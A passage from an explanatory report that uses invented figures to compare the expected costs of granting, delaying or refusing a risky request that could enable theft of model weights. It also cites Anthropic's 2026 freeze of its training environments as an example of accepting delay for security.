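To compare the options using invented numbers, suppose each day of delay costs $70,000, including the harm from leaving faults undiscovered, and a theft of the weights would do $10 billion of harm, mostly to people outside the company. The isolated machines take two days to prepare and reduce the chance of theft by 90 per cent. Refusal delays the work by the full 14 days. The table gives the total expected cost of each option if granting the original request adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of theft, and if it adds a 1 in 5,000 chance.

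| Decision | Total at 1 in 20,000 | Total at 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant the request as written | $500,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Prepare isolated machines first | $190,000 | $340,000 |
| Refuse | $980,000 | $980,000 |

Preparing the isolated machines is cheapest in both cases. Granting the original request would cost less only if it raised the chance of theft by less than about 1 in 64,000, and nobody could reliably estimate a difference that small. Refusing the request is better than granting it in its original form at the higher risk, but worse at the lower one.

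As with the finance server, the result changes if the approver counts only the company's losses. If the company would bear $1 billion of the $10 billion loss, a 1 in 20,000 chance of that loss would make the original request appear to cost $50,000, compared with $145,000 for the isolated machines.

The numbers are easy to dispute, especially the cost of a theft. A developer might also exaggerate the cost of delay, because its researchers and sales staff both want the work finished. Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer can accept delays longer than two days when it considers security or training quality important enough. In April 2026 it froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month while it rebuilt the system around them, and it flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security,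 reliability and privacy work. Anthropic gives no estimate of the cost, but two days to prepare some isolated machines would be small by comparison.
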